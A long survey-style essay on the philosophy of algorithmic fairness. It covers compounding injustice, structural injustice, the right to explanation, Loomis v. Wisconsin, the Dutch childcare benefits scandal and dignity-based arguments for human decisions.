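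A tool that scored job applicants at random could pass a bias audit, but Narayanan thinks it would still demean people by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use tools that score applicants to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centers, so the harm falls mostly on people with low incomes. An audit of one tool cannot detect this, because its data don't include applicants for better-paid jobs, who aren't screened this way. Narayanan calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the audit distracts from the tool, which itself distracts from a hiring process that does not work.

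Public pressure over discrimination has fixed some systems. For example, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women. Narayanan thinks such successes are rare because the root cause of the harm usually lies elsewhere. Sometimes a disparity is a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement, and sometimes people have no way to appeal, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

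In other cases, the disagreement is political. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighborhoods that it selected for efficiency and cost, and Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one. Narayanan considers this unjust, but he thinks democratic politics has to decide how much past injustice a retailer must make up for. In his view, scholars can try to change public opinion, but they cannot settle the matter with a definition. He may be right about who has the authority to decide, but majorities can accept unjust answers, and anyone who wants to change their minds still needs an argument about what justice requires.

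### From algorithms to bureaucracies

Narayanan concludes that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the organization, the people it judges and the society around them. He calls looking for it in an algorithm's statistics "effectively a category error". Ben Green and Lily Hu made a similar complaint in 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They wrote that treating the impossibility theorems as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory".

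Kentucky provides some evidence for Narayanan's view. When the state introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An auditor could not have predicted the statewide disparity from the scores alone.

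Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", from how they set goals to how they decide individual cases. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials find out what they value by choosing between concrete policies, rather than agreeing on their values first and then looking for the best policy. A learning algorithm, however, needs an explicit goal from the start, and programmers often choose it. According to Narayanan, the move to algorithms in organ transplants has favored maximizing the total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

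He also wants researchers to measure harms that fairness studies usually ignore. In one study he cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. Detention does definite harm to prevent a crime that might never have happened. If people think a month in jail is half as bad as a robbery, jailing someone for a month does more good than harm only if they would otherwise have had more than a 50% chance of committing a robbery. Stevenson and Mayson found that people dread even short periods in jail so much that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people with such a risk. If they are right, equalizing a tool's error rates would not make detention based on its predictions just.

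All this is a good reason to study more than the algorithm, but "category error" is too strong. If Kentucky's scores had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, that would have been a defect in one part of the system and a reason to fix that part.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes two ways in which past injustice can affect data. If sexist managers gave women bad reviews, a model trained on those reviews will underestimate women, and more accurate data would solve the problem. But if the state underfunded a girl's school and she learned little there, a record of her weak skills is accurate, so improving the data would not remove the injustice.

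Hellman argues that everyone has a moral reason not to compound injustice. People compound an injustice when they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to do something that worsens the harm to the victim. Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices charges Amy more, and the abuse then costs her money as well. Hellman says an employer also compounds injustice by rejecting Aliyah for lacking skills that her underfunded school did not teach her, even though the employer's reason is her lack of skills rather than her schooling.

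Using different data may not avoid the problem. Darnell earns little because employers discriminated against him. A lender who knows that using income disadvantages Black applicants might use credit history, health and marital status instead, but discrimination can affect all of these too.

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) recounts that a US court reasoned similarly in 1969, when it prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs at their company. Her principle is modest, because other reasons can outweigh it. She accepts that it may make a difference only for people whose skills or credit fall slightly short.

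### Patterned inequality

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, the legal scholar Eidelson (2021) agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be wrong. But he objects to their future effects, whatever caused the present inequality. He thinks inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait like race. Employers start to use race as a sign of skills they can't observe, people who expect this have less reason to acquire those skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Segregation worsens the damage because one person's failure reduces the opportunities of friends and neighbors. Stigma then leads everyone else to accept the result as normal.

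Eidelson's objection would therefore apply even to an omniscient employer who hired exactly the people who would do the job best. Real predictions make the problem worse, because talented people from a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising on paper. Suppose 70 of the 100 best applicants come from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group. If a model recognizes 56 of the 70 (80%) but only 15 of the 30 (50%), the disadvantaged group makes up 21% of the top applicants it finds, instead of 30%.

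Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a wrong in itself. He thinks two other points explain what is wrong in Amy's case. She is badly off through no fault of her own, which is a reason not to burden her further, whatever the cause, and the insurer may seem to accept the abuse by making use of it. To check this, he imagines a state that uses a personality test for violence to decide on early release. One prisoner does badly because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Hellman replies that their intuitions may simply differ.

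Hellman's discussion of misfortune makes her position harder to defend. She imagines Brett, a parole applicant whose father and brother are in prison. If having criminal relatives predicts reoffending, she is open to the idea that the state has a reason not to hold this against him, although nobody wronged him. But if misfortune counts as much as injustice, it no longer matters how someone became disadvantaged, and a general concern for the badly off explains both cases. Hellman would need an example in which an institution owes more to a victim of injustice than to someone equally disadvantaged by bad luck. The state might owe more to Aliyah, whose school it underfunded, than to someone who missed school through illness. But that looks like a duty to repair its own wrongs, which Hellman treats as separate.

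In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that algorithms rarely violate some versions of the duty not to compound injustice. He also suspects that this duty gets some of its appeal from another, which he calls the proportionality duty.

Eidelson's view also has a drawback. It supports a rejected Black applicant mainly because hiring her would improve the overall pattern, so it gives no similar support to someone equally disadvantaged who belongs to no socially important group. The view also depends on consequences. If a bank relaxed its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, and many of them defaulted and lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. Eidelson accepts that his argument would then favor the stricter criteria, despite the larger disparity in loans. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen relies on consequences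 more generally. He holds that indirect discrimination by algorithms is bad when and because it causes harm, and that the amount of harm depends partly on how vulnerable the person and the group already are.

### Race, sex and social structure

Some researchers test for discrimination by asking whether a person would have received a different result had only her race or sex been different. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from sex to, say, a student's choice of department, and calculate what would follow from changing one variable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this method misrepresents what sex and race are. They compare them with religion. A person's religious status consists of her beliefs and practices rather than causing them. Similarly, if a society steers women toward certain departments and careers, this is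 part of what it means to be a woman there. In their view, the diagram wrongly implies that one could remove the arrow from sex to department while sex kept its meaning and all its other effects.

If they are right, removing sex from a model's data while keeping department and career does not make the model neutral, because those traits are part of what sex is. But the argument doesn't show which traits an employer may use. If most social facts about a person are part of her race or sex, an employer can hardly avoid using race and sex, and needs another principle, such as Eidelson's, to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

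In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should look beyond race and sex to the conditions people live in. Their co-author Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew on feminist political philosophy in 2022 to argue that fairness research should investigate structural injustice, not only how particular decisions distribute goods.

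Also in 2022, Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach connected structural injustice with procedural justice. To treat like cases alike, an institution has to know which cases are alike, and they argue that an algorithm alone cannot judge this well enough in an unjust society. For instance, two benefit claimants may both have moved three times in a year, one to follow work and the other because landlords discriminated against her. An official would have to find out why each of them moved before deciding whether to treat them the same.

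Tang and colleagues propose measuring "social determinants", which are conditions that people in the same place or institution share, such as school funding per pupil. A zip code is only a label for a set of these conditions, but a government can improve the conditions themselves, such as the quality of local schools. Researchers often leave such information out. For example, the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, contains no addresses.

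In Tang and colleagues' model of college admissions, an applicant's preparation depends only on whether she comes from a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are more likely than majority applicants to come from the poor one. A preference based on race alone then favors a minority applicant from the rich region over a majority applicant from the poor region, who had worse schools. Tang and colleagues conclude that remedies based only on race or sex can create new structural injustice. However, their model leaves out any effect of race on preparation within a region, such as teachers expecting less of Black pupils than of others in the same school.

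### Models that work worse for people already wronged

Lazar and Stone think that injustice in society also affects what engineers owe people when they build a model. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, they argue that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. They mention exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Such a failure results from injustice and helps to sustain it. It is more serious if the developers could have avoided it, if its cause is itself unjust, or if a powerful organization endorses the model.

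The principle does not imply that Hedden's coin predictor is unjust. Lazar and Stone say that its unequal performance is an innocent statistical effect, in a case with no background injustice and nothing at stake. They add that such abstract cases may leave out the features that make real models unjust.

What the principle requires depends on what counts as a disproportionate loss. If new training data raised a model's accuracy from 70% to 80% for a disadvantaged group and lowered it from 90% to 89% for everyone else, the principle would presumably require the change. It is less clear whether it would do so if everyone else lost eight points. The principle also gives no grounds for objecting to Eidelson's omniscient employer, whose predictions are perfect for every group. Lazar and Stone would leave that problem to people with the authority to make the decisions. They warn that engineers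 who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for directing police patrols. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other finds crimes that have just happened, using cameras spread evenly across a city. Both send more patrols to minority neighborhoods, where segregation and poverty have raised the rate of violent crime, so innocent residents there face more needless stops. The predictive system seems less fair, even though both have unequal error rates and both compound injustice in Hellman's sense.

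Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a counterfactual test. The auditor imagines a similar world without the relevant injustice and asks whether the evidence would still be informative there, which is different from asking whether it would exist. Without segregation, cameras might record fewer crimes in these neighborhoods, but a recording would still show where a crime took place, so video passes. Historical records fail if they predict crime only because discriminatory housing policy led to segregation, disinvestment and poor schools, which in turn led to unemployment and crime. Records of theft at a busy station pass, because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

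Officials should be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish or restrict people, but such evidence can strengthen the case for helping them. For example, a medical treatment is less likely to work for patients with unstable housing if they miss appointments or can't store their medication. A hospital should hesitate to refuse treatment on this evidence, but it has an extra reason to offer transport or help with housing. Evidence that diabetes makes a drug less effective passes the test, even when poverty caused the diabetes, because the drug would work no better for a diabetic patient in a just world.

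This test makes Eidelson's point about the personality test more precise, since the personality test would also be just as useful without the injustice. It gives a different result from Hellman's principle in Aliyah's case. Weak skills would predict weak performance even in a just society, so the evidence against her passes this test.

The test's results can depend on how one describes the evidence. In a just society, a burglary's neighborhood might predict little, but burglaries might still tend to recur where they had recently happened. The same police records support both predictions. Loi and colleagues accept that a recent run of break-ins on one block would pass the test. One therefore has to test each pattern a model uses, which is difficult when the model combines hundreds of details.

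The test also requires guesses about a society nobody has observed. Eidelson thinks criminal history would surely predict reoffending even without injustice, while Loi and colleagues think that link could well disappear. They reply that reasonable confidence about such a society is enough. This is a good answer for cameras but a weaker one for criminal records, which tools like COMPAS rely on. Even when the test gives a clear result, an innocent resident faces the same stop whether the police came to her street because of a camera or a forecast.

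### What one institution can do

A common reply to all these arguments is that a single lender or agency cannot repair a society. Hellman's insurance case shows how a company that tries can lose money to competitors. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Fifty are victims of abuse with expected claims of $900 a year, and the other 950 have expected claims of $300. The insurer could charge everyone $330 and break even. But a competitor that charged the 950 only $300 could win them all, and the first insurer would be left with 50 customers who each pay $330 and cost $900. Hellman concludes that a law may have to bind all insurers, and she cites a 2015 count of 42 US states that prohibited at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

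The reply therefore limits what an insurer must do on its own, but not what a legislature should require of all insurers. It is also a weaker excuse for a benefit office, which has no competitors.

Another reply is that accurate information can help disadvantaged people. Hellman agrees that a lender with more data might find predictors of repayment that owe less to past discrimination than income does, but she thinks this will happen only if programmers tell the algorithm to look for them. If doing so makes the predictions much less accurate, that is a sign that their earlier accuracy depended on the effects of injustice. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, treats risk as a product of structural forces and prediction as a way to diagnose them, and proposes responding to risk with support. For example, a city can use crime predictions to decide where to install street lights or pay for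 mediation between neighbors, as Loi and colleagues suggest.

Fairness measures can be useful in the same way. Narayanan considers them "at best diagnostics" that might alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and thinks nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Hellman gives unequal error rates a similar role, as a reason to investigate. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since a hiring tool that scores applicants at random would have no gap either.

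## The view that people are owed reasons and a hearing

Proponents of this view hold that an institution with power over people's lives owes each of them notice of a decision, the reasons for it, a chance to answer and a way to correct errors. These are demands of procedural justice, and they don't depend on how anyone else fared. An institution could deny all of them to everyone without failing any fairness measure. For example, an employer that scores job applicants at random has no gap between groups to explain, but a rejected applicant can still object that nobody told her how the employer decided or gave her a chance to show that it had made a mistake.

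### Fewer mistakes, and respect

One argument for hearings is that they reduce mistakes, because claimants usually know things about their cases that aren't in their files. Suppose the benefit office holds a hearing for everyone its first tool flags, and the hearings clear 75% of the innocent people flagged (105 people) and 5% of the overclaimers (28 people). The share of penalties that are correct rises from 80% to 94% in both groups. But 5% of innocent people in the first group are still wrongly penalized, compared with 1.25% in the second, the same four-to-one ratio as before.

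Good procedures can leave unequal results in place in health care too. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's influential approach requires a health service to publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, let patients challenge decisions, and submit to regulation that enforces these requirements. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs 2023) tests this approach against kidney transplants in the United States. An early policy favored close tissue matches in order to gain the most healthy years of life from each organ. Because most donors were white, patients of color received fewer transplants, although the policy ignored race and fair-minded people could accept a close match as a relevant reason. Heinrichs concludes that a just procedure also needs someone to measure its effects on different groups.

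Respect may require an institution to tell people which factors counted in a decision even if they find no error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The benefit office might therefore have reason to keep its hearings even if they almost never changed a decision, although anyone who valued them only for catching mistakes would want to save the money. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) develop this idea through what they call duties of consideration, which a decision-maker owes to the person she is deciding about. Some of these duties concern evidence. For example, she must not ignore available evidence or use evidence that is morally inadmissible. Others concern how she gets from the evidence to a decision. An official who follows the output of an opaque system may violate both kinds of duty. Grant and colleagues treat this as a weighty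 reason against such systems, which leaves open that other reasons might outweigh it.

The argument from respect is harder to separate from the argument about mistakes than it looks. If the official had no power to change the decision, a hearing would be only for show, and arguably more insulting than no hearing. Respect seems to require that a good answer could change the decision, even if few claimants have one.

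### When the rules are in the code

In American law, due process requires government agencies to give people notice and an opportunity to be heard. Agencies must also let the public comment on many new rules before adopting them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) was an early argument that automation undermines both protections. It explains that programmers inevitably alter rules when they translate them into code, and agencies then use that code to decide individual cases under rules the public never saw. In Colorado, for instance, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing may not expose such errors, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right.

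The usual legal test for how much process the government owes makes this worse. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the person's interest and the value of an extra safeguard in preventing errors against the government's costs. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault in the code that has cost 1,000 claimants $500 each. The examination would cost a hundred times what is at stake in any single case, but it would recover $500,000 for all the claimants together. Citron therefore proposes partly replacing the contest between a claimant and an agency with systematic quality control. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes similar safeguards for scoring systems generally, with regulators testing the systems and individuals getting a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

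Testing the code would not replace everything a hearing does. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that fines every speeding driver, including one rushing to the hospital to see a sick relative. The code applies the rule correctly, so the driver's best argument is for an exception.

### Informed self-advocacy

English courts can strike down an official decision that rests on an irrelevant factor, and the traditional example is someone's red hair. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* points out that people can challenge a decision on this ground only if they know which factors the official took into account.

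In *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations because they have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy". This means being able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest is strongest in dealings with institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. In Washington, D.C., teachers lost their jobs partly because of a complex proprietary model of their performance, and they could find nobody to explain why. They couldn't contest the assessment or learn what would have led to a better one.

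Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants would not have known what the test was supposed to show or how well it did so. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know both the rule used to make a decision and the main reasons for that rule. To plan ahead, they also need to know what generally causes the outcomes the rule rewards, such as which habits help borrowers repay.

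These explanations can be quite general. Vredenburgh describes an Australian program that looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without seeing how the program had handled their own file.

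Vredenburgh expects critics to object that detailed, personal explanations would burden institutions too much, and that simple ones might not help the people who receive them. She would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, and give people free access to experts who can interpret it. Caseworkers in Indiana used to help welfare claimants in this way. After the state automated the system, claimants received notices of a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which signature was missing.

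A high-level description of a complex model may also be wrong. Programmers often produce one by training a simpler model to imitate the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, one person in ten is given a rule that would have led to a different decision. Vredenburgh accepts that opaque systems must be abandoned if they distribute serious harms without giving people a chance to learn how to comply. Where a system distributes benefits, she allows vaguer explanations as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them.

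*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg 2025) rejects a general right, arguing that explanations are often unnecessary, infeasible or aimed at the wrong problem. Part of this is compatible with Vredenburgh's view, since she limits the right to high-stakes decisions and says that an explanation is useless without an appeals process. Institutions can also reduce the burden by explaining only when someone asks, as *Justifiability and AI* suggests for decisions of intermediate importance. That would not have helped Behm much, because an applicant who suspects nothing has no reason to ask.

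### Predictors that people can know and avoid

People can obey a criminal law only if they know what it forbids. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, applies the same reasoning to the personal details that police and courts use to predict crime, since a high risk score can lead to a search, detention or a longer sentence. She argues that officials may use a detail only if people can deliberately control it and know that officials use it. Any extra burden that people still can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the people who bear it, not by a lower crime rate for everyone else. Her requirement of control rules out using sex, age and living in a poor neighborhood, which most residents have little real chance of leaving.

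Police might object that criminals will game any predictor they know about. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only when a predictor is loosely connected to crime and easy to change without changing one's conduct. If police watch for bulk purchases of ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs, a would-be bomber who avoids buying it also makes his plan harder to carry out. The predictors that need secrecy are therefore those weakly linked to crime, and the state has a poor case for using them to justify searching innocent people.

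Complexity is also a weak excuse for secrecy. Jorgensen cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Anyone could understand that formula, but it would still fail Jorgensen's test of control, because defendants cannot control their age. She accepts that a tool restricted to permissible predictors may be too inaccurate to use against street crime, but sees more promise in using one against financial crime, where the suspects are better off and each offense has more victims.

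Jorgensen's view is hardest to accept when officials use scores only to show leniency. If a court released low-risk defendants whom it would otherwise have jailed, nobody would be worse off at first. She worries that the people left in jail would be the poorest and least powerful, and that the public would lose interest in reform. She may be right, but her view would require defendants who could go home now to stay in jail, which is a lot to ask of them.

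### Loomis v. Wisconsin

In the case of Eric Loomis, a court had to decide whether using a secret risk score in sentencing violated due process. In 2013 police in Wisconsin caught Loomis driving a car that had been used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to charges including eluding an officer. COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not test the score's accuracy because its workings were a trade secret, that the score described groups and so denied him an individualized sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

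The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers behind the score, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using sex made the scores more accurate. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. It also required reports that contain a score to warn judges that the company keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it overestimates the risk posed by minority offenders. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

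Checking the answers would have let Loomis correct a false record of, say, three earlier arrests instead of two. It would not have told him whether the third arrest mattered or whether the tool gave arrests too much weight, so he could not have argued about either. The warnings don't supply this information. According to Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action*, the report in Loomis's case already said that COMPAS compares offenders with similar groups and does not predict whether a particular person will reoffend. That gives a judge a reason to be cautious, but it gives the defendant nothing to answer. The demand for independent reasons is a stronger protection, because Loomis could dispute those reasons. It works only if the judge would have given the same sentence without seeing the score, which an appeal court can hardly verify.

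### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a learning algorithm to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not have told the parents why. Without using the algorithm, the authority also investigated everyone who used a childminding agency it suspected of fraud. It stopped many of these families' payments before establishing that they had done anything wrong.

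Mistakes had severe consequences because the authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. A parent who had received €12,000 but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay the full €12,000. If officials decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a normal repayment plan. Parents often did not know which document was missing or what the authority suspected, and some who later asked for their files received pages almost entirely blacked out.

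Parents had a formal right to object and to go to court. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so many of those who got a hearing lost. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority, the legislature and the courts had all failed, and called the result an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, usually at least €30,000, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality.

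An explanation of the risk score would have helped parents challenge the use of nationality. It would have done little about the repayment rule, which came from human officials and judges who stated it fairly openly. Vredenburgh's emphasis on influence over the rules fits this part of the scandal better than a right to learn how an algorithm reached its result. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* adds that a decision-maker is accountable only if it must justify its conduct and may face a sanction when the justification is inadequate. For years, the tax authority faced almost no sanctions.

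### Measuring the reasoning

Some machine learning researchers also think that equal outcomes are not enough, and try to measure the fairness of a model's reasoning. In 2018, for example, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed asking people which details are fair to use, and scoring a model by the share of people who approve of every detail it uses. If 80% approve of using prior convictions, but only 50% approve of using both those and relatives' criminal records, a model that uses both scores 50%.

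Another approach compares the explanations for decisions about similar people. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, imagine a lender that approves a man mainly for his credit score and a financially similar woman mainly for her employment history. Both get the loan, so measures based on outcomes don't detect the difference. To find such cases, Popoola and Sheppard match each person in a dataset with the most financially similar person in the other group who had the same outcome. They then calculate how much each detail contributed to the model's score for each person, relative to a common baseline.

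The choice of baseline matters. Suppose the man earns $60,000, the woman earns $62,000, and the average incomes of their groups are $50,000 and $55,000. Against these averages, his income counts for 10 and hers for 7, although the model treats income the same way for both. If the baseline is $50,000 for both, the figures are 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference. If the model gave women's income half the weight, her figure would fall to 6, and the test would reveal the unequal treatment.

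Popoola and Sheppard tried this on artificial data, two standard datasets on credit and income, and real mortgage applications. After earlier methods had made the models' outcomes fair, the explanations for their decisions still differed considerably between matched people. Training the models to give consistent explanations substantially reduced these differences but modestly lowered performance. The results are useful evidence that equal outcomes can hide unequal treatment, but they are not conclusive in any one case. Matched people may differ in non-financial details that the model also uses, and those details, rather than race or sex, could explain the difference.

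A dishonest developer can also deceive auditors who see only a model's outputs. Common explanation methods probe a model with slightly altered inputs, and the developer can build a model that recognizes such inputs and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard 2026), a survey by the same researchers, concludes that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. It adds that even when explanations are consistent across groups, some people may be less able than others to understand and act on them.

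None of these measures gives people a hearing. A hiring tool that gave the same weight to every applicant's time in a balloon-popping game would pass a test of consistent reasoning, but applicants would have no way to argue that the game is irrelevant to the job. The measures also mostly compare how people are treated, whereas on this view a person is owed reasons however others are treated. Surveys about which details are fair to use come closer to a hearing because they give the public some influence over the rules, but the person being judged has no say in the decision.

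### Human reasoning is opaque too

A common objection is that this view holds machines to a double standard. A judge can't fully explain her own thinking, and the reasons she gives may be rationalizations. The legal scholar Michael Selmi calls the human mind the ultimate black box. Critics conclude that if society accepts sentences from judges, it can accept scores from COMPAS. Philosophers disagree about the double standard. John Zerilli and colleagues argued against it in 2019, and Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended it in 2022.

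The objection is strong against anyone who demands a complete account of how a model works, but much weaker against Vredenburgh, who applies the same right to bureaucracies and says that people don't usually need to know an official's real motives. When a judge gives written reasons, a defendant can compare them with the evidence and the law, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence if the reasons don't support it. Written reasons are useful even if they leave out some of what influenced the judge, because she is supposed to change her decision if she cannot justify it. An explanation that software attaches to a score afterwards can't change the score unless an institution appoints someone who can hear a person's objection and set the score aside.

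If opacity is wrong in an algorithm's decisions, it is just as wrong in decisions made by people. The Dutch officials who refused repayment plans, for example, had reasons that were often no easier to obtain than an algorithm's.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she could not be relied on to pay. The credit agency would not properly explain to her how it had reached that result.

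The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right. Loomis had no comparable way to get an independent body to look at the weights in COMPAS.

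The ruling supports self-advocacy more by showing people how to get a different result than by helping them challenge the rule. If the agency tells a customer that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the result, she knows what to aim for. But to challenge the rule, she would need to know why income should count so heavily for a €10 contract. The right also covers only decisions that count as automated, although the Court's earlier *SCHUFA* ruling included credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

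The EU's AI Act adds a right that also applies when a human makes the final decision. People seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system can ask the organization that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Tech Policy Press, in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, presents both laws as protecting fair procedures as well as fair results. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear how much people can use the new right before those dates.

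## The view that dignity requires a human decision

Some philosophers and lawyers think respect for human dignity sometimes requires a human being to make the decision. Suppose the benefit office automates its hearings too. Its software sends a claimant the reasons it flagged her, processes her reply, corrects a mistake in her file and then stops her payments anyway. On this view, the office may have wronged her even though she received reasons and had a chance to answer.

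### What dignity forbids

The best-known account of dignity comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people use one another as means all the time, as a passenger uses a bus driver. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, draws on the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Peter Schaber, who read Kant as asking whether the person could consent to the treatment. Nobody can consent to coercion or deception, because both give people no choice about the purpose they serve. On this reading, an employer wrongs applicants if it secretly uses a friendly chat to score their personalities. A benefit office that openly scores everyone is harder to fault, because an honest claimant who wants the system to stay solvent has a reason to accept checks, even on herself.

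Respecting dignity also means not degrading people, that is, not treating them as if they had less moral worth than others. Hellman argued in 2008 that discrimination is wrong because it degrades people. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal lists ways in which people feel their dignity is violated, which include being used as interchangeable means, being humiliated by being made helpless, and having what they offer rejected. Aizenberg and van den Hoven apply this list to algorithms in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020). They think that opaque and biased decisions humiliate people by making them helpless, and that automation can make whole communities of workers feel superfluous.

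Taking away people's control over their own lives can violate their dignity even when it doesn't insult them. If a company secretly compiled a flattering profile of someone and used it to decide which job advertisements she saw, doing so would not degrade her, but she would still lose some control over how others see her and what she does next.

A human official can deceive, degrade or control people at least as well as a machine can. Supporters of this view therefore need a further argument to show that dignity requires a human decision.

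### The object formula

Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court interprets this with the "object formula", under which the state must not treat a person as a mere object of its actions. In 2006, the court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes, because shooting one down would treat the passengers as objects and deprive them of their rights.

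The formula forbids too much if taken literally. The court acknowledged in a 1970 wiretapping case that people are often objects of the law, since they have to obey it whatever their interests. It therefore asks whether the state treats a person in a way that calls into question her status as a subject, meaning someone who has value for her own sake. According to Orwat, the legal scholar Wolfram Höfling suggests checking whether safeguards preserve that status when one person is subordinate to another.

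The court has applied these ideas to personal data for more than fifty years. Its 1969 microcensus decision concerned a compulsory survey of a sample of households. The court wrote that the state may not forcibly catalogue someone's whole personality, as if taking inventory of a thing. It still upheld the survey, whose disputed questions were about holiday trips.

In the census decision of 1983, the court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, people may in principle decide who learns their personal data and how others use it. The court reasoned in part that people who don't know what the state knows about them may stop using their freedoms, for instance by staying away from a political meeting. It accepted the census itself but struck down rules that let other authorities use the answers for their own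 purposes.

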